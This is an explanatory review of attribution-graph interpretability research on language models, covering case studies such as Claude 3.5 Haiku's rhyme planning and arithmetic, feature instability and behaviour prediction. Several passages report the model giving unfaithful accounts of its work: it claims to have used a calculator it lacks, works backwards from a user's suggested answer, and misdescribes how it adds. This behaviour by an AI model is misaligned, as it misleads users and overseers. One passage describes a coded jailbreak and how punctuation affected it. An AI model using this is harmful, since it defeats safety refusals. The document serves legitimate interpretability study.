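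When researchers change a feature, they calculate the altered MLP outputs once, hold them at those values up to a chosen layer, and let the later layers run. They usually keep the original attention weights as well. Adding the feature's contribution at every layer it writes to could count part of the effect twice, because in the original model a change at layer 2, for example, may already cause part of the change at layer 3.

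This procedure guarantees some of the results. Suppose that, according to the graph, feature A activates B, B activates C, and C makes the token X more likely. If the researchers suppress A and hold the outputs fixed up to B's layer, B must fall by the predicted amount. This is not evidence for the graph, because the experiment only repeats the calculation that produced the edge from A to B. A fall in C or X is evidence, because they come later and might not fall. Other parts of the model can cancel the effect, or the link from B to C may not exist.

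Lindsey and colleagues consider the effect on the model's actual output the most important check. A change in a feature is hard to interpret because the feature belongs to the transcoder and its name is a human guess. The output is a word anyone can read, and it comes after the layers that the researchers hold fixed. The check is most convincing when the graph implies a particular new word, because very few disturbances would produce that word, though almost any large one would change the answer.

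Testing an explanation by changing features and checking the output can still mislead. Ameisen and colleagues found that setting features to zero often wasn't enough to change the answer, so they set them to negative multiples of their normal values. They suspect this was necessary because their interventions capture the mechanisms incompletely. They also typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. A change that appears only at an unnatural strength shows that the features can drive the output, but it is weaker evidence that they normally do.

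Keeping the attention weights fixed can reverse a result. In one case study, a coded request tricked Claude 3.5 Haiku into starting to give dangerous instructions, and it refused only when it began its second sentence with "However". The researchers switched off features for the start of a new sentence. The model then mostly refused directly, without the "However", if attention was fixed, but it went on complying if attention was free to change. They also tested the model without changing its internals. If it needed a sentence break to refuse, forbidding punctuation should delay the refusal, and doing so did make the trick somewhat more effective.

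Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the cases that worked, which they acknowledge are a biased sample and describe as existence proofs. One good case can show that a mechanism operates on a particular prompt, but not how often it operates. It can also refute a general claim such as "language models never prepare a word in advance".

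### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", it might have memorised the answer, or it might first identify the state and then its capital. The graph contained evidence of both. Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for saying a capital to promote "Austin". Dallas also connected directly to "Austin", which Lindsey and colleagues interpret as a shortcut alongside the two steps.

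If the graph is right, the model should handle the state and the request for a capital separately. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

The strongest evidence comes from replacing the Texas features with California ones, which changed the answer to "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, there would be no reason to expect that answer. The researchers had found the California features by tracing the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". They made similar swaps with other places, but had to insert the features more strongly for some that weren't US states, perhaps because those features fit the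 mechanism less naturally.

Similar swaps worked across languages. Lindsey and colleagues asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, then replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. The model gave a suitable synonym in the language of each prompt, though the synonym features had to be about four times as active as in their original prompt to change the answer. The researchers could also replace "small" with "hot", or change the language of the answer, without disturbing the rest of the computation.

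The graphs for these prompts were missing an important step, from "opposite" and "small" to "large". That step seems to work by changing what the model attends to, which the method doesn't trace. An intervention can still confirm that a group of features matters when the graph doesn't show how.

In a medical example, the model read about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a mild headache, nausea, severe pain in the upper right abdomen and mildly raised liver enzymes. The model suggested asking about visual disturbances. The prompt never mentioned pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for that condition were active and promoted the answer. When the researchers suppressed them, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, a common symptom of bile duct and gallbladder disorders, which were also in the graph as an alternative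 diagnosis. Lindsey and colleagues warn that this is a simple textbook case and doesn't justify trusting the model's medical answers without an expert.

### A rhyme in place before the line begins

Anthropic says the researchers set out to show that Claude wrote poems without planning, going word by word and choosing a rhyme only at the end of each line. They expected the graph to contain one path that ensured the last word rhymed and a parallel path that ensured it made sense.

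"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" examines a couplet in which the model followed a line ending in "grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". On the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". These word features then made the model more likely to end the line with "rabbit".

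The experiments that changed the ending to "habit" or "green" are the evidence that the model uses these features. Lindsey and colleagues repeated the "green" experiment at each token in turn, and it had an effect only at the line break.

The planned word also affected the middle of the line. The researchers traced the word "like" and found that the "rabbit" features promoted features for making a comparison, which led to "like a starving rabbit". Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed this transition to one that suited "habit".

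The researchers then tried the intervention on a random sample of 25 poems, inserting either "rabbit" or "green" at the planning position. The model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. This is better evidence that the result generalizes than a single couplet, but it only tests whether an inserted plan can control the line and doesn't measure how often the model plans on its own. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The transcoder may lack features for some words, or the model may not always plan.

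According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Hanna and Ameisen later studied rhyme planning using two criteria that a claim of planning could fail. The features must represent the word before the model writes it, and they must affect whether the model writes it; the "rabbit" features meet both criteria.

### Two paths to 95

Claude 3.5 Haiku can answer 36 + 59 without writing out any steps. In the graph, one path estimated the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. Another path computed the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activated a feature for that pair of endings, which activated one for sums ending in 5. The two paths combined to give 95.

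Lindsey and colleagues compare the features for pairs of endings to a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such an intermediate step. Suppose a feature's input is one amount that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second. Then its inputs obey

input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four amounts. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, both inputs on the left are above its threshold, so at least one on the right must be too. A feature that responds to every sum of 5 would therefore also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model can't recognise a sum in one step, but it can first recognise narrower combinations and then bring together those with the same result.

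To test whether the paths were separate, the researchers set features to the negative of their normal values. Negating the features for either number's last digit suppressed the last-digit path and left the estimate mostly intact. Negating the features for approximate size did the reverse.

When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. But when they suppressed the feature for the final 9, it answered 91, although the same reasoning would give 92. They advise interpreting such numerical patterns cautiously. The answer 98 is also consistent with ordinary longhand addition, since 39 + 59 is 98. The model's separate estimate of "about 92" is better evidence against longhand addition, which has no step that produces such an estimate.

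The feature for a 6 and a 9 also worked outside arithmetic problems. It was active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. Counting 36 volumes from 1959 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This result is more convincing than 98 and 91 because the last digit changed as the feature's label implied, in a text that contained no explicit sum.

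The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer 95 in that same conversation and found the same features as before. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, while training gave it a different way to add. The graph is incomplete, so the model may also have done some carrying that the features missed, but its explanation leaves out the estimate that the researchers could see and alter.

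### Unknown names and invented facts

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku responds that it can't find a record of him. But when it continues the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside an assistant conversation, it writes "pickleball". Lindsey and colleagues wanted to know what stops it from guessing when it acts as an assistant.

The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that seemed to be active by default. General features of a conversation with the assistant and features for unfamiliar names both activated them directly. The researchers hypothesized that a known name would switch them off. Attribution graphs normally include only active features, so a graph for a known name wouldn't show the "can't answer" features being switched off. The researchers had to compare a prompt about Michael Batkin with one about the basketball player Michael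 Jordan. With Jordan, features for known people and known answers were active, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features.

Activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt made the model name a sport, and Anthropic says it chose chess quite consistently. Suppressing them on the Jordan prompt sometimes made it write words suggesting uncertainty. But activating the features for unknown names wasn't enough to make it refuse to answer the Jordan prompt. Many of the interventions also had to be strong to work. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

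The researchers then studied a mistake the model made without any intervention. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The model probably recognised Karpathy's name, which switched off its default refusal even though it hadn't learned the title of any of his papers. This explanation covers one invented fact, and other kinds of error may have other causes.

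### A written calculation with no trace inside

Lindsey and colleagues also compared written reasoning with the internal steps behind it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it using the square root of 64, in line with what it wrote. It can't easily compute the cosine of 23,423. Asked for that, it claimed to have used a calculator it didn't have and gave a number, but the graph contained no sign of a calculation.

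In a third version, the user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The model still had to find the cosine and multiply it by 5. This time the graph showed features for the suggested 4 and for division by 5 leading to 0.8, which the model presented as the cosine. It had worked backwards from the user's answer to find a value that would produce it.

The evidence for working backwards is better than the evidence for guessing. The researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 and for dividing by 5, and each change moved the model away from 0.8. When they varied the suggested answer, the model's reasoning consistently ended at whatever number the user had given. In the square-root problem, by contrast, a false suggestion never changed the final answer. Anyone can test the effect of different suggestions without access to the internals. The graph also shows the division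 by 5, an intermediate step missing from the model's written reasoning.

When a graph shows no calculation, researchers can't confirm the finding by intervention because there is nothing to suppress. The calculation might have happened in the error nodes. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the model could have been doing computations they couldn't see, such as favouring values near 1 or −1 because cosines are often close to them. They also started with a clear guess about what they would find, which people checking a new model wouldn't have. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) takes up their suggestion to automate such checks. It traces selected tokens in a model's reasoning and builds a small graph for each sentence.

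The same problem arises when researchers use tracing to look for dangerous behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their method found nothing wrong with a model, this should only modestly reduce the suspicion that it is dangerous, because there would be a significant chance they had missed something.

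## How much the tools see and what they cost

The two Anthropic papers give several percentages, rather than a single measure, for how much of a model's computation an attribution graph captures. Each is a share of something different, so it makes no sense to average or multiply them.

| Figure | Model | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| About 50% | 18-layer research model | Selected next tokens on which the replacement model's top choice was the same as the original's |
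| 11.5% | 18-layer research model | MLP output that the transcoder failed to reproduce (normalised error, averaged over layers) |
| 21.7% | Claude 3.5 Haiku | The same |
| About 25% | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Prompts the researchers tried for which a graph gave them satisfying insight |
| About 50% | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Poems they investigated in which they found features for planned words |

Ameisen and colleagues got the 50% match with their largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, which has 10 million features. They took random passages from a public collection of text, but kept only tokens that the model predicted correctly and with less than 80% confidence, to filter out uninteresting ones. The replacement model might do better on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens, but the match could be worse on tokens the original model got wrong, which the test left out.

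The test is strict because one error anywhere in the replacement model can change the answer. If each of the 17 layers with an MLP had an independent 4% chance of such an error, the chance of getting through all of them without one would be 0.96^17, or about 50%. The real errors are not independent, but the calculation illustrates how a replacement model whose transcoders reproduce most of each layer's output can still give a different answer from the original model half the time. The Dallas and "rabbit" examples come from Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the reconstruction error was nearly twice as large.

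The figure of about a quarter is Lindsey and colleagues' own judgement of their success. They also chose the prompts, so the figure is a poor guide to how often the method would work on requests to a deployed model.

### Scoring a single graph

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much a graph relies on error nodes. Completeness is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from features or prompt tokens rather than error nodes, giving more weight to the nodes that influence the answer most. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the answer that researchers can trace all the way back to the prompt.

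The second score falls faster as the chain gets longer. If an answer gets 80% of its input from features, and those features get 80% of theirs from prompt tokens, with error nodes supplying the rest, completeness is 0.80. The second score is 0.80 × 0.80, or 0.64, because only that share of the influence traces back to the prompt. A third step of the same kind would lower it to 0.51.

Ameisen and colleagues give a single-prompt example with similar scores. The 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", and the graph for this answer had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer instead of a cross-layer transcoder, completeness was almost the same, at 0.78, but the replacement score was only 0.37. Across their 260 test prompts, switching to cross-layer transcoders brought the biggest improvement,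 and adding more features brought large but diminishing returns.

Pruning lowers completeness further, because the removed nodes count as errors. For one acronym prompt, the default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70. A looser setting left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87, and a stricter one left 27 nodes and 0.58. Pruning usually cut the number of nodes tenfold and reduced the behaviour the graph explained by about 20%.

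The simplified diagrams in the two papers leave out still more, and nobody has measured how much. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately dropped features that are necessary but dull, such as those that mark a prompt as a maths problem. They chose not to score the simplified diagrams because a low score would partly reflect these omissions.

### Whether the copy reacts like the original

A graph could score well on completeness and still describe a mechanism that the original model doesn't use. To test for this, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much later features changed in the original model. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the influence the graph assigned to each pair of features was 0.72. A correlation of 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs in the same order, and 0 would mean that the rankings were unrelated.

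That is fairly good agreement, but the comparison ignored whether an effect was positive or negative. Some of the agreement was also nearly guaranteed, because the procedure holds MLP outputs fixed for the first few layers after a change.

They also compared the local replacement model as a whole with the original. They made the same change in both and measured how far each model's activations moved from their normal values at every later layer. One layer after the change, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, which means their directions were about 37 degrees apart. The match got much worse over further layers. The size of the shift was further off than its direction, especially with larger dictionaries. The researchers kept attention fixed in both models, so the test left out any effects that work by changing attention.

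These results seem to conflict with the case studies, in which changing a feature usually had the expected effect on the answer. One reason is that the case studies tested something easier, whether changing a whole group of features moves the result in the right direction. Ideally, researchers could predict how changing any one feature at any layer would affect any other. Ameisen and colleagues can do this reasonably well a few layers ahead and much less well many layers ahead, so the most trustworthy part of a graph is probably a short stretch that someone has tested.

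### What the graphs leave out

Error nodes are the easiest gap to notice because the graph shows where they are. They are likely to be worst on unusual text. In one example, a user asked for malicious software in a sentence with scrambled letters and random capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to anything in the request. This is a serious problem for safety work, since people who try to get around a model's restrictions often write prompts very unlike ordinary text.

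Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also leave some of the model's activity unexplained. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, researchers who built circuits from SAE features interpreted only small ones, with a faithfulness of 0.21, where 1 would mean matching the full model. Removing the error nodes, which hold the activity that SAEs fail to capture, severely disrupted the model, so the features people could interpret depended on activity they couldn't.

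Another gap comes from fixing the attention weights, which prevents the graph from showing why the model attended to a word, and sometimes that is the interesting question. Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph links the first "Sally" directly to the answer. The model presumably attended to that "Sally" because "Aunt" came just before it, but the graph doesn't show this. Researchers had already explained this kind of copying in small models without MLPs, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that the new method might be a step backward here.

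The same thing happens with multiple-choice questions. The model had to say whether World War II ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865, and it answered B. In the graph, a feature for text that follows "(b)" promoted the answer "B", but the graph didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was correct. Working by hand, the researchers then found three features that seem to respond to the correct option, and interventions confirmed that these mattered. The rest of their explanation is conjecture. They report many cases in which fixed attention made a graph essentially useless.

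The graphs also omit features that are switched off, even when their being off affects the output, as with the "can't answer" features. Comparing two similar prompts can reveal these features, but researchers then need an idea of which prompts to compare. This undercuts a main attraction of the method, which was that they could explore a model without a hypothesis.

Even the active features may be at the wrong level of detail. In feature splitting, the dictionary divides a concept among many narrower features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. In feature absorption, a specific feature takes over some of the cases that belong to a general one. The general feature can end up representing "US cities except for New York and Los Angeles", and anyone who labelled it "US cities" would wrongly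 expect it to respond to New York.

Feature splitting makes it hard to tell whether a mechanism generalises, because two prompts can use different features for the same step. A bigger transcoder leaves less for the error nodes to account for, but its features have also tended to be less general. Researchers have proposed hierarchical dictionaries, which would keep both broad and narrow features.

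### Features that change with the training run

Training an SAE starts from random numbers set by a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the seed. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on one MLP of Meta's Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. They saw the same problem in three language models. SAEs that keep a fixed number of the highest scores were less stable across seeds than those that use the older penalty on feature strengths.

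Paulo and Belrose conclude that nobody should treat an SAE's features as a complete list of those the model "truly" uses. They studied SAEs, not cross-layer transcoders, but the two are trained similarly enough that a second transcoder might well give a graph with different parts for the same answer.

The instability may do less harm than you might expect from the 30% figure. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independently trained SAE. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect, and most responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

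Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features from different runs tend to lie in the same region of the activations. Similarly, two people could each describe every point on a floor without sharing a direction, if one used north and east and the other used north-east and north-west. On this view, much of the variation between runs comes from an arbitrary choice of axes. That is reassuring if the goal is to reconstruct activations, but less so for attribution graphs, because their explanations consist of individual features and the names people give them.

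### Passing one test and failing another

Keeping only a circuit tests whether it is sufficient for a task, and removing it tests whether it is necessary. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, explain why the two tests can disagree. They call sufficiency "faithfulness" and necessity "completeness", which is different from the completeness score for attribution graphs.

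It depends on how the parts work together. The table shows one case where the model can do a task with either A or B, and another where it needs both.

| The model needs | Proposed circuit | Keep only the circuit | Remove the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | Task still works: pass | Task still works through B: fail |
| A or B | A and B | Task still works: pass | Task stops working: pass |
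| A and B | A | Task stops working: fail | Task stops working: pass |
| A and B | A and B | Task still works: pass | Task stops working: pass |

In the first row, an explanation that names only A passes the test of keeping the circuit, even though it misses B, a complete backup. This problem probably isn't rare, because Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms working in parallel on almost every prompt they studied. If a safety team removed A to stop a harmful behaviour, B would still produce it.

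Most automatic methods for finding circuits are prone to this mistake because they start with a normal run and disrupt one connection at a time. If A and B back each other up, disrupting either one changes very little, so the method may discard both or keep only the one it tests last. Chen and colleagues add the reverse procedure, which starts with a run on an altered prompt and restores one connection at a time. Restoring either A or B then brings back the behaviour, so the method finds both. On its own, however, the reverse procedure misses parts that only work together.

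They tried the combination on three simple language tasks in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Removing the circuits found this way did more damage than removing circuits of the same size found by disruption alone. The combined method also found more consistent circuits across 30 seeds. But when they removed everything except the circuit, both kinds performed about equally well.

Well-known circuits can also fail strict tests. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) tested two circuits built into a model by hand and four discovered in trained models. The tests checked whether the circuit does as well as the full model, whether removing it eliminates all the information relevant to the task, and whether every connection in it is necessary.

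The two built-in circuits passed all three tests. Of the discovered circuits, the one that continues a repeated sequence, such as A B C A B with C, failed only the first test. A circuit that completes documentation for computer code passed only the third. The circuit that answers "Mary" in the sentence about Mary and John going to the shop failed all three, as did one that picks a year later than a given year. The tests are demanding, and Shi and colleagues stress that the discovered circuits were still far from random collections of parts. Removing a fifth of the connections from two of them made little difference, so the published versions were larger than necessary.

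### Attempts to see more

An attribution graph covers one prompt. To cover more, researchers can study the weights between transcoder features, which are the same for every prompt. But millions of features read from and write to the same vectors, so almost every pair has some connection, including pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues checked about 150 million tokens and found many such pairs even among those with the largest positive weights.

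They tried to filter these out by taking into account how often two features are active together:

adjusted weight = raw weight × average(source × target) / average(target)

where "source" and "target" are the two features' activations. A pair with a raw weight of 5 that is never active together gets an adjusted weight of 0. If the raw weight is only 0.5 but the source always has an activation of 4 when the target is active, the adjusted weight is 2. Many more of the strongest connections made sense after this adjustment.

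However, if one feature reliably switches another off, the two are never active together, so the adjustment gives their connection a weight of 0 as well. The method therefore misses the kind of link that matters for the "can't answer" features. The researchers mostly found the general weights hard to understand, but most connections were interpretable when they restricted the analysis to features active on two-digit addition.

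Attention needs a different extension. If a head's query and key are each a sum of features, its score for two positions is a sum over pairs of features:

score = sum over all pairs of (query-side activation × key-side activation × weight of the pair)

In the "Aunt Sally" example, such a sum could show a large contribution from a feature for "the current word is Aunt" paired with one for "the previous word was Aunt", which would supply the missing reason. But 200 active features at each position would give 40,000 pairs for one head and one pair of positions, and several heads may contribute. Ameisen and colleagues describe this approach and its drawbacks among their future directions, and Anthropic published a follow-up in July 2025 that traces attention through interactions between features. The follow-up's method can show why a head attends where it does, which the original graphs could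 not, but it leaves researchers many more connections to read.

Developers could change the model instead of improving the tool. OpenAI did this in November 2025 with weight-sparse transformers, in which training forces most of the parameters to be zero. Each part then has few connections, so the model's circuits should be easier to follow. Barez and colleagues class weight-sparse training as interpretability by design. Studying these models doesn't provide direct evidence about the models people already use, because a normally trained model may do the same task in another way.

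Barez and colleagues also cover the Jacobian lens, which they group with methods for interpreting a model's intermediate activations. A Jacobian is a table of how much a slight change in each input to a calculation changes each output. Methods in this group can help people read what a layer contains, but reading one layer isn't enough to trace the chain of steps that an attribution graph is meant to show.

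### Computing time and human time

Before researchers can trace a model's answers, they have to train a transcoder for it. Ameisen and colleagues estimate how many hours this would take on a single H100, an Nvidia AI chip, for two of Google's open models.

| Model | Transcoder features | Training tokens | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 2 million | 1 billion | 210 |
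| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844 |

The larger job would take eight chips about 20 days. It takes 18 times as much compute as the smaller one for a model 4.5 times the size, because it also uses more features and more text. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers trained the largest transcoder on about 16 billion tokens.

This only has to be done once for each model, and groups can share the results. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced a library for making attribution graphs of popular open models, along with a website for exploring them. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for training cross-layer transcoders. It cites Goodfire's replication of circuit tracing on a simple mechanism that researchers already knew.

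Human time is harder to share because someone has to read every new graph. Anthropic estimated that this takes a few hours for a prompt of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method succeeds on a prompt, a trained person can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has a clear overall picture within one to two hours, though testing it can take longer. Other groups also rely on people. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, human experts derived the final circuit from each graph.

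Current models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. Analyzing a 5,000-token reasoning text with one graph per token would take 15,000 hours at three hours per graph, or almost nine years for a person who works 1,700 hours a year. At ten minutes per graph, with no testing, it would still take 833 hours, or about 21 forty-hour weeks. If only a quarter of the graphs gave satisfying insight, 3,750 tokens would remain without a good explanation.

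The graphs would also grow. With 235 active features per token, as in the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 50-token prompt has about 12,000 active features before pruning. By the end of the 5,000-token text, there would be more than a million.

Nobody would trace every token, since many are easy to predict from the words around them. Tracing 20 tokens at three hours each would take only 60 hours, but someone would have to know which 20 to choose. If they chose by reading the model's reasoning, they would be relying on the text the tracing was meant to check.

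## Predicting behaviour on inputs not yet seen

Researchers used an attribution graph to predict how a model's answer about Dallas would change when they replaced its internal representation of "Texas" with that of "California". But they kept the prompt the same and had already recorded the computation they were altering. We can't infer from their success how the model will answer an untraced question about another state, or whether it will take the same two steps if the question is misspelt.

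In the everyday sense, predicting a model's behaviour means predicting how the unaltered model will answer a new input. This is harder than predicting the effect of altering the model, because the new input may set off a different computation from the one researchers studied.

Anyone who has both the model and the new input can simply run it, so a prediction is useful mainly in two situations. Developers may want to know how a model will treat a whole class of inputs before any of them arrive, which is what compact proofs do for very small models. Or they may already have the model's answer but no way to check whether it is right. (Forecasting how new training data will change a model is a separate problem.)

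### Two rules that agree on familiar data

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) set up a case in which a model's past answers can't be used to predict its future ones. They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of parentheses as valid or invalid, and the models could learn either of two rules. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones at any point when the string is read from left to right.

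Every training string satisfied both the counting rule and the nesting rule, like "(())", or neither, like "(()))". All the models learned to label such strings with at least 99% accuracy. Li and colleagues then tested them on 1,000 strings that satisfy only the counting rule, such as "())(".

| Symbol | Opened so far | Closed so far | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
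| ) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| ( | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The string is valid under the counting rule, which uses only the last row, where the totals are equal. It is invalid under the nesting rule because the difference falls below zero at the third symbol. Every test string is likewise valid under the counting rule and invalid under the nesting rule, so a model's nesting accuracy is the share of test strings it labels invalid.

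The models differed widely on these strings. Sixty-six labelled every one valid, 28 labelled at least 90% invalid, and only three labelled all of them invalid. Another 18, each with a single layer, used only the first symbol, so they would label "())(" valid because it begins with "(". They can't have relied on this shortcut for the familiar strings, where it gives many wrong answers. Li and colleagues suspect that it is left over from early training, and that the models had learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on new ones. If so, part of a network can have no detectable effect on familiar inputs and still determine the answers to new ones.

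### Forecasting the rule from attention

To forecast which rule a model would follow, Li and colleagues examined how each attention head divided its attention among the symbols when the model reached the end of a string. They call a symbol a violation if more parentheses have closed than opened by that point, as with the third symbol in "())(". A head tracks violations on a string if a single cut-off separates its attention to the violations from its attention to everything else. In this example, a head would qualify if it gave the third symbol a weight of 0.5 and the others 0.1 each, or if it gave the third symbol 0.1 and the others 0.25 each.

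They looked for heads that did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of symbol. One-layer models had no such heads and never learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with at least one such head labelled most of the test strings invalid. But only 68% of the models that labelled most of the test strings invalid had such a head, so the forecast missed the other nesting models.

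Li and colleagues also tested forecasts on held-out models. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Basis of the forecast | Held-out models, chosen at random | Models from a held-out training setting |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Presence of a violation-tracking head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
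| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

The training settings are the model's depth, its number of heads per layer, and its weight decay, which pushes parameters towards zero during training. For a model trained in a familiar way, knowing these settings was more useful than examining its internals. Internal evidence became valuable when the combination of depth and weight decay was new, which is arguably closer to what a developer faces with a new model.

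The forecasts in the last row make the result weaker evidence of understanding. They came from a standard machine-learning classifier that used summaries such as the largest attention weight and contained no concept of a violation, yet they were about as accurate as the forecasts based on the heads. Knowing what the heads track gives people a reason they can read and check, but it doesn't seem to have made the forecasts more accurate.

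### A pattern that hinders the rule it predicts

If the violation-tracking heads carried out the nesting rule, removing their attention patterns should make the models worse at following the rule. Li and colleagues tested this by forcing every head in a model to spread its attention evenly over all earlier symbols.

The effect of ablation depended on the type of head. A violation-detecting head consistently gives violations more attention than other symbols. A sign-matching head attends to the violations if the last symbol is itself a violation, and to the other symbols if it isn't. In "())(", only the third symbol is a violation, so a sign-matching head would favour the other three. Ablation lowered the nesting accuracy of models with violation-detecting heads, as one would expect. But it raised the nesting accuracy of models with sign-matching heads, even though the presence of either type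 was about equally good evidence that a model followed the nesting rule.

A pattern can therefore predict a rule even when it hinders that rule. Similarly, large brakes are a fairly good sign that a car is fast, although they slow it down. Li and colleagues suggest that the sign-matching heads may be a side effect of learning to nest, or may malfunction on new data. Li and colleagues found the same contrast, with smaller effects, when they flattened one head at a time.

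This result concerns only heads that Li and colleagues classified by their behaviour on the new strings. A forecaster can classify heads only by their behaviour on familiar strings, and ablating heads classified that way tended to lower nesting accuracy for both types. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently attended to violations on the new ones. The experiment therefore shows that a predictive pattern can work against the rule, but it doesn't show that the heads behind the successful forecasts generally worked against it.

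Ablation reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average. The correlation between its effects on familiar and new strings was only 0.24, perhaps partly because the effects on familiar strings were nearly all small, which leaves little variation to correlate. Li and colleagues suggest that the models have backup circuits that compensate for the ablation on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones. If so, a component may still matter on other prompts even when ablating it changes nothing on familiar ones.

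### The same question in English

Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 larger transformers that turned English statements into questions. "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, because the two were the same word in the training sentences.

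In "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the first auxiliary is "doesn't", but the main clause's auxiliary is "does". A model that forms a question by moving the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while one that follows the structure of the sentence produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" All 79 models had the same architecture and were perfect on familiar sentences. They differed essentially only in their random starting parameters and the order of their training data, so no one could tell from their settings which rule each had learned.

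Li and colleagues looked for an early head that, just before the question began, gave more than a fifth of its attention to the main auxiliary on at least 80% of familiar sentences. They found one in 59 of the 79 models. Of these, 76% followed the structural rule on new sentences, accounting for 85% of all the models that did. That implies about 53 models (67%) followed the rule overall, so guessing "structural" for every model would be right about two-thirds of the time. The head is still informative, because only about 40% of the models without one followed the rule. On held-out models, the AUROC was 0.76.

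Ablating these heads changed almost nothing, on familiar or new sentences, so the models seem not to have needed them. This may be a clearer case of prediction without a causal role than the parentheses example, where the sign-matching heads did affect the answers, but in the wrong direction.

### Predicting mistakes from the parts a model uses

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, found that causal evidence does matter for predicting behaviour. They worked mainly with Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct and tried to predict whether its answer to a prompt would be correct. Half the answers in each test set were right and half were wrong, so always predicting "right" would do no better than chance.

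They used five tasks:

- Names: say which of two people is mentioned only once, as in the sentence about Mary and John.
- Prices: decide whether an item's price lies between two amounts.
- Cities: name the country a city is in.
- Exam questions: choose the right option in a multiple-choice test.
- Harry Potter: obey an instruction to pretend not to know the books when asked which book a passage comes from.

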